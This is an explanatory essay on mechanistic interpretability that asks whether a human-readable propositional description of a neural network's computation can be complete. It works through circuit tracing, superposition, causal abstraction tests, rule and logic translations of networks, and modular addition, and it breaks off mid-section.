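# Can a human-readable description of a neural network's computation ever be complete?

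## What happens inside a network, and what is a propositional description of it?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what AI systems do in terms a person can understand. Most current systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output by doing arithmetic on very large collections of numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers. A researcher who has studied a network describes it in statements like "at this point the model has recognised that the text is in French". A readable description of the whole network would be a huge collection of such statements, perhaps with some logical formulas. Whether such a collection could ever be complete, leaving out nothing the network computes, is an open question.

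Parts of the question belong to mathematics and the philosophy of mind. Other parts can now be tested by experiment, because there are tools that write the descriptions automatically. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one such tool, a pair of language models. One model turns a network's internal numbers into text, and the other rebuilds the numbers from that text alone. Anthropic used the tool in safety audits of two of its Claude models before releasing them.

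One of the clearest successes so far came from an older method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have reproduced the ending of a similar sentence from its training data.

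Inside the model, the researchers found a group of components, which they labelled "Texas", that became active before the answer appeared. To test whether these components mattered, they intervened, meaning they changed the model's internal state and watched the output. Suppressing the "Dallas" components weakened the "Texas" ones and made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "say a capital" components made it answer with something other than a capital. The researchers then ran the prompt again with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which components stood for California. When they replaced the Texas components with these in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

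We therefore have good reason to think that "The model first works out Texas" is true. It is harder to judge how much of the computation this sentence covers, because that depends on what calculations the network performed and on what kind of description a sentence is.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each unit holds a number, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. One unit's influence on another is its number times the weight of the connection, a rule that has not changed since *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) set it out for an earlier generation of networks. The receiving unit adds up these influences and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training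 adjusts the weights. The weights then stay fixed, like the program in an ordinary computer, while the numbers in the units change with every input.

A language model such as Claude is a transformer, a type of network that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as communication through a shared channel, which they call the residual stream. Each token position has its own running vector. The model is a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020), and every layer takes the current vectors as input, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Within a layer, an attention step moves information from one token's vector to another's, and then a block of ordinary units, the multi-layer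 perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Because layers only add, the state at any depth is a plain sum:

vector after layer *n* = the token's starting vector + everything that layers 1 to *n* have added at that position

After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the end of the text into a score for every possible next token. In the Dallas case, "Austin" scores highest. From here on, "activation" means the vector that the network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. This vector may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

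A single entry in that list usually means nothing by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire space of the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would change the individual numbers but not the model's behavior. We therefore have to look for any information the vector carries in directions through the space. Units also have to share the stream's dimensions to pass on their results. An MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the units in the first 25 layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

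### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers call a direction or pattern in activations a feature when they take it to stand for one property, such as the state of Texas or the fact that a text is in French. The textbook illustration comes from vectors for single words, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands close to "queen", as though gender and royalty were separate directions. More generally, if feature 1 has the direction W₁ and is present with strength x₁, feature 2 has W₂ and x₂, and so on, the activation is

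x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) work with this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but acknowledge that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature. They consider three working definitions and advise against settling on one too early. Every later claim that a model "has a feature for" something is therefore somewhat imprecise.

"Toy Models of Superposition" trains small networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction and b is a constant offset. In one example, there were five features and h had two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent most of the time, the network kept more than two, and their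 directions were no longer all at right angles. Superposition means that a vector carries more features than it has dimensions.

Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another. If five directions are spaced evenly around a plane, neighbours lie 72 degrees apart, and a feature present at full strength registers on a neighbouring direction at cos 72°, or about 0.31, even if the neighbouring feature is absent. An offset of −0.31 followed by the ReLU removes this false reading. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present at once, their contributions add up to 0.62, and half of that gets through. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can hold many more features with little interference, because they contain enormous numbers of directions that are almost at right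 angles. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, though many of the field's methods now assume it.

The best-known of these tools is the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal code. In the sparse version, the code has far more entries than the activation has numbers, and training penalises using many entries at once, so each activation is expressed as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the most famous application, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues, whose largest dictionary had 34 million entries with only about 100 active at a time. One entry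 responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Just under half of the entries seemed interpretable (Claude did the interpreting), and the bridge entry could also respond to other bridges. The autoencoder does not learn names for its entries. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that training rewards accurate reconstruction from few entries and does not depend on whether anyone can read them. A person or another model labels each entry afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active.

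For the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It learns to imitate what the MLP layers compute, rather than to rebuild an activation as a sparse autoencoder does. Researchers can therefore substitute it for those layers and trace which feature feeds which. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues call the result a replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*. The "Texas" components are features of this replacement model.

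### Propositions, attitudes and symbols

A propositional description of a network is an account made of statements, in ordinary language or in logic, that can be true or false. A proposition is what someone asserts by uttering a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the things that are primarily true or false and that different people can believe, doubt or deny in common. An English sentence and its German translation can express the same proposition. The same sentence can also express different propositions when different people use it. If Smith in London and Ramirez in Madrid both think "it is raining", Smith may be right while Ramirez is wrong, so they must believe different things.

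A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing that it will rain, wanting it to, or giving it a probability of one in four. Chalmers argues that a useful account of an AI system must specify these attitudes, because a list of active concepts leaves too much open. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is known, it matters a great deal whether the system believes that an earthquake has happened or has an earthquake as a goal. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which would lie in a network's activations, from dormant ones, which would lie in its weights. The stored information that Austin is the capital of Texas would then belong to the weights, and whatever happens with Texas midway through processing the Dallas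 prompt would belong to the activations. It is disputed whether a network believes anything in the full sense, but Chalmers allows for looser counterparts of belief and desire that even a thermostat would have.

The parts of a sentence are symbols. In the tradition that Smolensky argued against, a symbol both refers to something in the world and can be moved, copied and combined according to rules. A network may use many small numerical operations to do what a symbolic program does in one step, such as fetching an item from memory, and none of those operations corresponds to a word.

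Sentences and vectors therefore differ in two ways. A feature can be present in a vector at strength 0.2 or 0.9, but a word is either in a sentence or not. The words of a sentence are also separate pieces that stay the same wherever they appear. *The best game in town* (2022), a survey of evidence for language-like thought across psychology, lists discrete constituents and "role-filler independence" among the core properties of a language-like format. "Dallas", for example, contributes the same thing whether it is the container or the contained. By contrast, the contents of a vector under superposition share the same numbers. *Distributed Representation*, a philosophical analysis of such codes, treats this as their essential property, with a single point in a space representing many contents at once.

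"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so adding up the vectors for *dog*, *bit* and *man* gives the same total for both. A network that distinguishes the two sentences needs some other way to represent who bit whom. Chalmers describes work from 2023 and 2024 by Feng, Steinhardt and others that found one candidate. When a model reads that Greg lives in Italy, the vectors for "Greg" and "Italy" come to share values in one part of the space, and the researchers could recover the proposition by detecting the match. This worked for simple miniature worlds with a fixed set of names and countries, but it suggests that an activation can carry something with the structure of a proposition without resembling a sentence.

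### What "the model first works out Texas" leaves out

Against this background, the sentence about Texas does quite well. It places an intermediate step between question and answer, and it implies that replacing Texas with California should change the capital to match, a prediction that could have failed. The check is also fairly independent of the explanation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku itself produced "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld, who are critical of much current work, treat the Dallas case as the best standard available, though they note that the manipulated features still belong to the replacement model.

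Even so, the computation had more than one chain of steps, though the word "first" suggests only one. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut to "Austin" alongside the route through Texas, and parallel mechanisms of some kind in nearly every prompt they examined. The account also leaves out part of the computation. The replacement model reproduces the original's activations imperfectly, so the researchers make up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also took the attention patterns from the original model as given, so the explanation doesn't cover why information moved from one word to another. Then they pruned the weaker connections and merged related features by hand into groups, one of which they named "Texas".

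A propositional description also leaves out matters of degree. In some of the swaps, the researchers had to inject the substitute features more strongly before the answer changed. The substitute in these cases was not a U.S. state, and the researchers suspect that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism. The description "works out Texas" does not include how well a feature fits.

The sentence goes beyond the evidence in one respect. Active "Texas" features represent a concept, but "works out" implies that the network has concluded a proposition, roughly that the state in question is Texas. The swap supports the proposition, since whatever occupies that place in the computation determines which capital the network outputs. It is much weaker evidence that the network holds the proposition as a conclusion, because a belief, a supposition and a bare association could all have responded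 to the swap in the same way.

The Dallas prompt was also one on which the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and write that even in those cases "there is almost always more to the mechanism" than their narratives convey. Some of the omissions could probably be fixed by adding sentences about the shortcut, each merged feature, and each strength to three decimal places. With enough of these additions, the description would become a list of the network's numbers in English, accurate but useless to a reader. What would a description have to contain to be complete, and could a person still understand it?

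## What would make a description complete?

People could call a description of a network complete for at least five reasons:

- It predicts every output.
- It lets a reader rebuild the network's internal state.
- It predicts the effect of every intervention.
- It names every distinction the network uses.
- It answers the question that a particular reader has.

A description can meet one of these standards and fail the others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a thirteen-unit network that illustrates this and is small enough to check by hand. The network performs a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both.

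The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, and for now each of them is 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it differs, one of them is 1. The sum p = h₁ + h₂ is therefore the size of the gap in the first pair, and q = h₃ + h₄ is the gap in the second. A second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output unit combines these into

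y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of 0 means "alike". When exactly one pair differs, y is 0.01, which means "not alike". The natural description, which we will call the pairwise description, is that the network checks whether each of the two pairs matches and compares the results.

### Five standards, one small network

The rule "the pairs are alike when an even number of the inputs are 1" is right for all sixteen possible inputs, so it is complete if only outputs matter. Nothing in the network counts ones, though. Saying that the network compares the first item with the third and the second with the fourth is just as accurate about outputs, but it is false about what happens inside the network. The inputs 0000 and 1100 both leave every hidden unit at 0, yet the first and third items match in 0000 and differ in 1100, so the hidden layers can't be holding the result of that comparison.

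A description that lets a reader rebuild the network's state may not explain it. On these inputs the first hidden layer has only nine possible states, so someone could number them and print a key. A reader given "state 4" could then restore all four values exactly without learning what the state does. Šekrst and Geld base their criticism of natural language autoencoders on this gap between identifying a state and explaining it. The pairwise description explains the outputs, but "the first pair differs" fits two states of h₁ and h₂, and a reader could not tell which one occurred. The network doesn't use that difference, because the next layer receives only the sum.

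We could not predict any output from a list of distinctions alone ("whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches"), because the list leaves out how the network combines them. Which distinctions a network uses also depends on the inputs. If every input is 0 or 1, the pairwise description covers the distinctions that matter. If we allow values in between, the sizes of the gaps also matter. When one gap is more than 199 times the other, y is positive, and the network classifies the input as "not alike" even though neither pair matches.

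Answering the reader's question may require much less than this. If someone only wants to know whether the order of the items within a pair matters, "The order doesn't matter" is a complete answer, even though it fails the other four standards.

### A perfect copy and a reader with limited time

Most of these standards are easy to meet if length doesn't matter. A table of the small network's outputs has sixteen lines. With thirty yes-or-no inputs, the table would have more than a billion lines and take 34 years to read at one line per second. Records of internal states are also long. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per position, on prompts of 15 tokens. Writing down the residual stream once per layer for a single prompt would take 138,240 numbers. Every standard therefore needs a limit on length, set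 by how much a reader can take in.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin used a related point to argue that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read, instead of opaque models with explanations added. If an explanation agreed with the model in every respect, she argued, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model somewhere, which gives people a reason to distrust both.

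Rudin's argument seems right for the most demanding standards. A description that let a reader rebuild every state and predict the effect of changing any unit would have to contain whatever the weights contribute to the computation, in one notation or another. But the argument doesn't distinguish leaving something out from getting something wrong. The pairwise description leaves out the whole second hidden layer, yet it makes no false prediction about the output for inputs of 0 and 1. Geiger and colleagues use a definition of abstraction in which a description ignores some of the distinctions in the detailed system but stays consistent with its causes and effects. Such a description can be exact about what it covers, and researchers can test whether it is.

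### How to test a description by swapping values

Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced an influential set of tests in 2022, when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the model's attention heads (the parallel parts that make up an attention step), and judged it by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A faithful circuit performs the task by itself about as well as the full model. A complete circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, which they tested by removing the same parts from the circuit and the model and comparing the performance of what remained. A minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts.

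A circuit could pass all three criteria even if people misdescribed what its components do, because the criteria concern only which components matter. Munigety, an independent researcher, reran the search in 2026 and found the main attention heads again. Munigety also trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and picked out fifteen features that responded selectively to particular names. Removing such features weakened the model's preference for the matching name, but the model was still right on 98% of prompts when all fifteen were removed at once. A description listing these features would be easy to read and would leave out most of what the model relies on, though this is one author's result on one small model.

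Causal abstraction goes further, because it tests a claim about what the parts do. It is a mapping from a network to a simpler algorithm under which interventions on the two have matching effects. In other words, for every change that the mapping covers,

translation of (the network's run after the change) = the algorithm's run after the translated change

The usual change is an interchange intervention, which replaces a value with the one that the same part would have had on another input. For the pairwise description, the test goes like this:

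1. Say where each step of the algorithm happens. The result of the first comparison, for instance, lies in h₁ and h₂, and it is "match" if the two are equal.
2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be 1000, for which the network answers "not alike", and the source 1100.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the first comparison the result it has on the source, which is "match". Both pairs now count as matching, so the algorithm predicts "alike".
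4. Run the network on the source and record h₁ and h₂, which are both 0. Then run it on the base, overwrite h₁ and h₂ with the recorded values, and let the computation continue. The output is 0, or "alike", as predicted.
5. Repeat this with many other pairs of inputs. The share of cases in which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The pairwise description scores 100%, but this falls well short of predicting every intervention. The score covers only states that some input produces. If we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1 by hand, the mapping labels them "match" because they are equal, but the rest of the network receives a gap of 2 and treats the pair as differing. No input produces this state, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. The swaps also never change the second hidden layer directly, because the description assigns no step to it.

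A description can also pass even if it specifies very little. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that a network's input-output pairs form a causal abstraction of it, with one variable for the input and one for the output. The sixteen-line table would pass by this standard. An exact description therefore answers Rudin only if it also specifies something about the steps between input and output.

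### When the mapping does the computing

A trained network rarely stores the result of a step in its own pair of units. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of individual units worked for a network trained on the pairs task. They found the comparisons along particular directions only after rotating the space of activations. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation until swaps in the network have the same effects as in the algorithm.

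This raises the question of how much freedom the mapping should have. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which one unit compares the first pair of inputs and another computes the final answer directly from all four. The output copies that answer, so the first unit's comparison doesn't affect it. But if we know the final answer and whether the first pair matches, we can infer whether the second pair matches. A mapping that makes this inference can present the circuit as running the pairwise algorithm.

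Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something much more general. If the mapping can use any reversible function, however complicated, then any network matches any algorithm perfectly, given five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
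- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild for a language model. Intuitively, the result holds because an activation that still contains all the information about the input also contains, in a sense, the answer to any calculation on that input. A powerful enough mapping can do the calculation itself, even if the network never does. Without limits on the mapping, claiming that a network implements an algorithm means little more than that the two give the same outputs.

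Sutter and colleagues tested whether a mapping that exists in theory can also be learned. They trained a three-layer network on the pairs task, with each item a list of four numbers, and used a second neural network as the mapping. Interchange accuracy for the pairwise algorithm was close to perfect at every layer. It was still above 80% when the three-layer network was untrained and had random weights.

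They then tested the indirect-object task on Pythia, a family of small open language models, using versions with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the match was perfect for untrained models. An untrained model doesn't identify indirect objects, so that ability must have come from the mapping.

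Other results in the same work suggest that the problem is less severe in practice. Linear mappings, which can rotate the activation space but not bend it, approached a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's own performance. The powerful mappings did badly too when the test sentences used names that were not in the mapping's training data, so testing on unfamiliar material looks like a sensible safeguard. Restricting the mapping to linear functions is another, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, so an experiment that does this can't do much to confirm that assumption.

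Linear mappings have since been shown to fail too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no competent speaker of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). In a Pythia model with a billion weights, they found a linear mapping, only slightly more flexible than a pure rotation, under which swapping the subject's gender pushed the verb towards singular or plural as the rule predicts. The activations had one direction that separated masculine from feminine subjects and another that could steer the verb. The mapping linked the two, so a swap along the gender direction moved the activation along the verb direction.

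The same team found a similar case in a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark suggested that language models might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, a linear mapping located a "carry" variable that performed well in swap tests. Deleting the two dimensions it occupied lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model apparently didn't need the variable. This is strong evidence rather than proof, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. A carry step could also still exist in some non-linear form.

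### How many explanations pass the tests?

Even if researchers agreed on a safe kind of mapping, several descriptions could still pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted them for a network small enough that they could try every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

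Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit's units could be consistently read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of about 536 ways, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for places in the network where the intermediate steps could lie. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another because they propose different steps or put the same step in different units.

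As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

It is hard to say how far this carries over to language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so there are few cases in which a wrong explanation could fail. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, but the trend beyond that was unclear. A language model does far more than a logic gate, which may rule out many false explanations of it. But it is also vastly larger, and nobody can list all its possible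 explanations to check. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation could not narrow the candidates to one.

How much the choice of explanation matters depends on what the reader wants. Any of the 45,543 explanations will do for predicting outputs, because they all agree on those, but the choice matters a great deal to a reader deciding which unit to switch off. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities and yield identical predictions. The comparison suits a reader who needs predictions or control, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which steps the network took and where. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each of the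 algorithm's variables lies.

A cautious researcher could assert only what all the surviving explanations share. For the XOR network, where two different algorithms got perfect scores, that may be little more than the list of outputs.

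## Can every network be written out in symbols, and how long is the result?

For any network that runs on a computer, the file that stores its weights and the program that applies them already form a complete description in symbols. Each weight in the file amounts to a statement that can be true or false, such as "The weight from unit 3 to unit 7 is 0.25." Together with the computer's rules for arithmetic, these statements determine every state the network can enter and the effect of every intervention on it. But nobody learns much from reading the file, so the remaining questions are whether there are other exact descriptions that a person could follow, and how long they are.

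### Sixteen rules for thirteen units

A network of ReLU units can always be written as a list of if-then rules. Each unit is on when its total input is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by weights and adds, so its output is a linear formula in the inputs. Each possible pattern gives one rule.

The thirteen-unit network from the previous section is a good example. This time, let its inputs take any value between 0 and 1. As before, p is the gap between x₁ and x₂, and q the gap between x₃ and x₄. Four questions settle which units are on:

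1. Is x₁ greater than x₂?
2. Is x₃ greater than x₄?
3. Is p greater than q?
4. Is the larger gap more than 199 times the smaller one?

If we ignore exact ties, every combination of answers can occur, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. When all four answers are yes, the rule is:

If x₁ > x₂, x₃ > x₄ and x₁ − x₂ > 199(x₃ − x₄), then y = 0.01(x₁ − x₂) − 1.99(x₃ − x₄).

The eight rules whose fourth answer is "no" all give y = 0. Together, the sixteen rules reproduce the network's output exactly for infinitely many inputs.

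*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) gives a general version of this procedure for fully connected networks, which have no attention. The questions form a tree, and each path corresponds to one pattern of on and off units and ends in the linear equation for that pattern. The questions are harder to read than those in an ordinary decision tree, such as whether a patient is over 65, because a single question can combine many inputs. The third question above combines all four.

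The number of rules can grow very quickly as a network gets larger. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer draws a line across a plane. Ten lines cut the plane into at most 56 pieces, fewer than the 1,024 combinations that would be possible if ten units could switch on and off independently. A second layer of ten units can then cut each piece into as many as 56 more. For ten such layers, with 100 units in total, the upper limit is 56¹⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ rules. Reading them all at one per second would take almost ten billion years. Trained networks may have far fewer rules, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

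In the small example, one sentence can replace the sixteen rules and be just as exact: "If the larger gap is more than 199 times the smaller, y is 0.01 times the larger minus 1.99 times the smaller; otherwise y is 0." This is possible because the rules repeat one pattern in different arrangements, and we noticed the pattern. A mechanical translation into rules doesn't find such patterns, and a network may not have any.

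### A sentence of logic for every transformer

Rules of this kind don't carry over directly to transformers, because attention blends information from different positions with smoothly varying weights. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) found that transformers can be described in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") with one addition.

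A sentence in this logic describes a text by quantifying over positions in it. For example, ∃i [a(i) ∧ b(i+1)] means that at some position there is an *a* with a *b* right after it. The addition is a majority quantifier, M, which means "for at least half of the positions". Consider texts made only of the letters *a* and *b*. The following sentence is true of exactly those texts that consist of some number of *a*'s and then the same number of *b*'s:

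Mi. a(i) ∧ Mj. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k,ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

At least half the letters are *a*, at least half are *b*, and no *b* comes before an *a*. The sentence is true of "aaaabbbb" and false of "aaabbbbb" and "baaaabbb".

The theorem is that for every log-precision transformer that gives a yes-or-no answer, some sentence in this logic gives the same answer on every text of every length. "Log-precision" means that the number of binary digits the transformer keeps for each number grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Some growth is necessary because a transformer may need to attend equally to all n tokens, giving each a weight of 1/n, and with a fixed number of digits 1/n eventually rounds to zero. This is mostly a theoretical concern, since Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a common 16-bit format allows equal attention over roughly 10⁸ tokens. The majority quantifier is also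 necessary. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), first-order logic without it can describe transformers with "hard" attention, a simplified kind, but is too weak for the soft attention of ordinary models.

In their proof, Merrill and Sabharwal first show that a simple electronic circuit can imitate each component of a transformer, using gates that count how many of their inputs are on and compare the count with a threshold. They then join these circuits, keeping the number of steps from input to output fixed however long the text is. Finally, they use a 1990 result that circuits of this type and sentences of this logic can recognise exactly the same sets of texts.

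This result weakens the common contrast between symbolic and neural systems, but it doesn't give us a readable description. The theorem sets no limit on the length of the sentence, and Merrill and Sabharwal leave the translation of real transformers to future work. They speculate that such sentences could help with interpretation, because every part states a condition on the input text, while a transformer layer only maps one set of vectors to another. Whether these sentences would help in practice depends on their length.

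The theorem also guarantees only that the outputs match, which is the previous section's weakest standard of completeness. It covers a single pass through the model, and the proof no longer works if the model can add tokens to its own input and continue from there, as a chatbot does when it writes a reply.

An exact description can explain very little, as one consequence of the theorem shows. For any input, there are two whole numbers such that the transformer's answer is a particular binary digit of one divided by the other. So "the model performs a division and reads off one digit" is, in a sense, a correct description of any transformer on any input. The difficulty lies entirely in defining the two numbers, which depend on the model and the text.

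### Are there more properties than descriptions?

These results concern what a network computes from its input. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument about the network's internal states that appears to rule out a complete description in principle. The argument compares two infinite collections.

The first collection contains all finite descriptions. A description in English, mathematics or computer code is a finite string of symbols. We could list all such strings from shortest to longest, alphabetically within each length, so they are countable, like the whole numbers.

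The second contains all properties of the network's states. A state is a list of numbers, and if those numbers can vary continuously, there are infinitely many states. A property, such as "the model is representing Paris", corresponds to the set of states that have it. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the sets we can form from an infinite collection are too numerous to list. Suppose the finite descriptions are d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and choose a different state for each: z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Now define a new property that each chosen state zₙ has exactly when dₙ is false of it. This property differs from each description dₙ on the state zₙ, so no description on the list picks it out. Some properties of the network's states therefore have no finite description.

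The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the numbers vary continuously. Real computers store each number with a fixed number of digits, so there are finitely many possible states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the gap then becomes one of length. If there are N states, there are 2ᴺ properties. We could describe any property by listing the states that have it, but the list may be impossibly long. For example, at 16 bits per entry, the number of possible activations in GPT-2 small has 3,700 digits, and specifying an arbitrary property would take one bit for each possible activation.

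Nearly all of these properties are irrelevant to what the network does. For inputs of 0 or 1, the first hidden layer of the thirteen-unit network has nine possible states, and therefore 2⁹ = 512 properties. The rest of the network uses only the two gaps, which sort the states into four kinds. Only 2⁴ = 16 of the properties depend only on the kind of state. The other 496 separate states that the rest of the network treats identically, so a description can leave them out without omitting anything about how the network computes its answer. Pierucci and colleagues make a similar point when they define a representation, which must reliably track some regularity and take part in the computation. They regard most of the possible properties as arbitrary or as noise.

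There is also a limit on how long a description the relevant properties need. If a network's behaviour depends on whether its state has some property, we can describe that property as "the states from which running the program produces this behaviour". This description is finite and never much longer than the program and the weights, so no property that a real network uses falls into Cantor's gap. The description might still tell a reader nothing. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that some of the properties models use match no human concept, but that is a claim about trained models, and counting can't establish it.

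### Facts that have no pattern

Information theory gives a stronger reason to expect long descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

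A network might learn the telephone numbers of a million people, each with seven random digits. Each number contains about 23 bits of information, so the whole directory contains about 23 million bits, or just under three megabytes. A network that answers every query correctly must store that much information in some form, and any description that predicts all its answers must contain that much too.

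The obstacle is the length of the description. Each line would be an ordinary proposition, such as "Ortiz's number is 4417092", but there would be a million of them. Someone could instead write "the network looks up the stored number", which is short and true but leaves out the numbers. Language models store many facts of this kind. Nothing about the word "Texas" implies that the capital is Austin, so a description of how a model answers questions about capitals must list the capitals to be complete.

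Incompressibility is less informative about the rest of a network. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, so researchers who fail to find a short description can't conclude that none exists. Short exact descriptions can also be useless. If a training run is exactly repeatable, the training program, the data and the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) together determine every weight. For a small network that learns arithmetic, all three might fit on a page, but they wouldn't explain how the network does arithmetic.

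### Adding numbers on a clock face

Researchers have found a short description that does explain something for one task, modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 59 hours, 30 + 40 = 11, because 70 is 11 more than a full turn. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers with a single layer and 512 ReLU units that had learned to do this without error. Such a model has roughly 200,000 weights, but a table of its answers needs only 59 × 59 = 3,481 lines.

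Neel Nanda and colleagues had worked out the main steps for a similar model in 2023. The network treats each number as an angle and adds the angles:

1. It places the number a on a circle, at the point (cos ka, sin ka). Here k is a multiple of 2π/59, so that 59 steps bring the point back to where it started. The multiple is called the frequency.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for their sum, (cos k(a+b), sin k(a+b)).
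3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos k(a + b − c). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 12, an answer that is off by five scores 0.994, because five steps of 12/59 of a turn come to almost exactly one full turn. At frequency 18, the same answer scores −0.987. The main model in the study used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If we weight them equally and add the scores, the correct answer gets 4 and the one that is off by five gets about 0.85.

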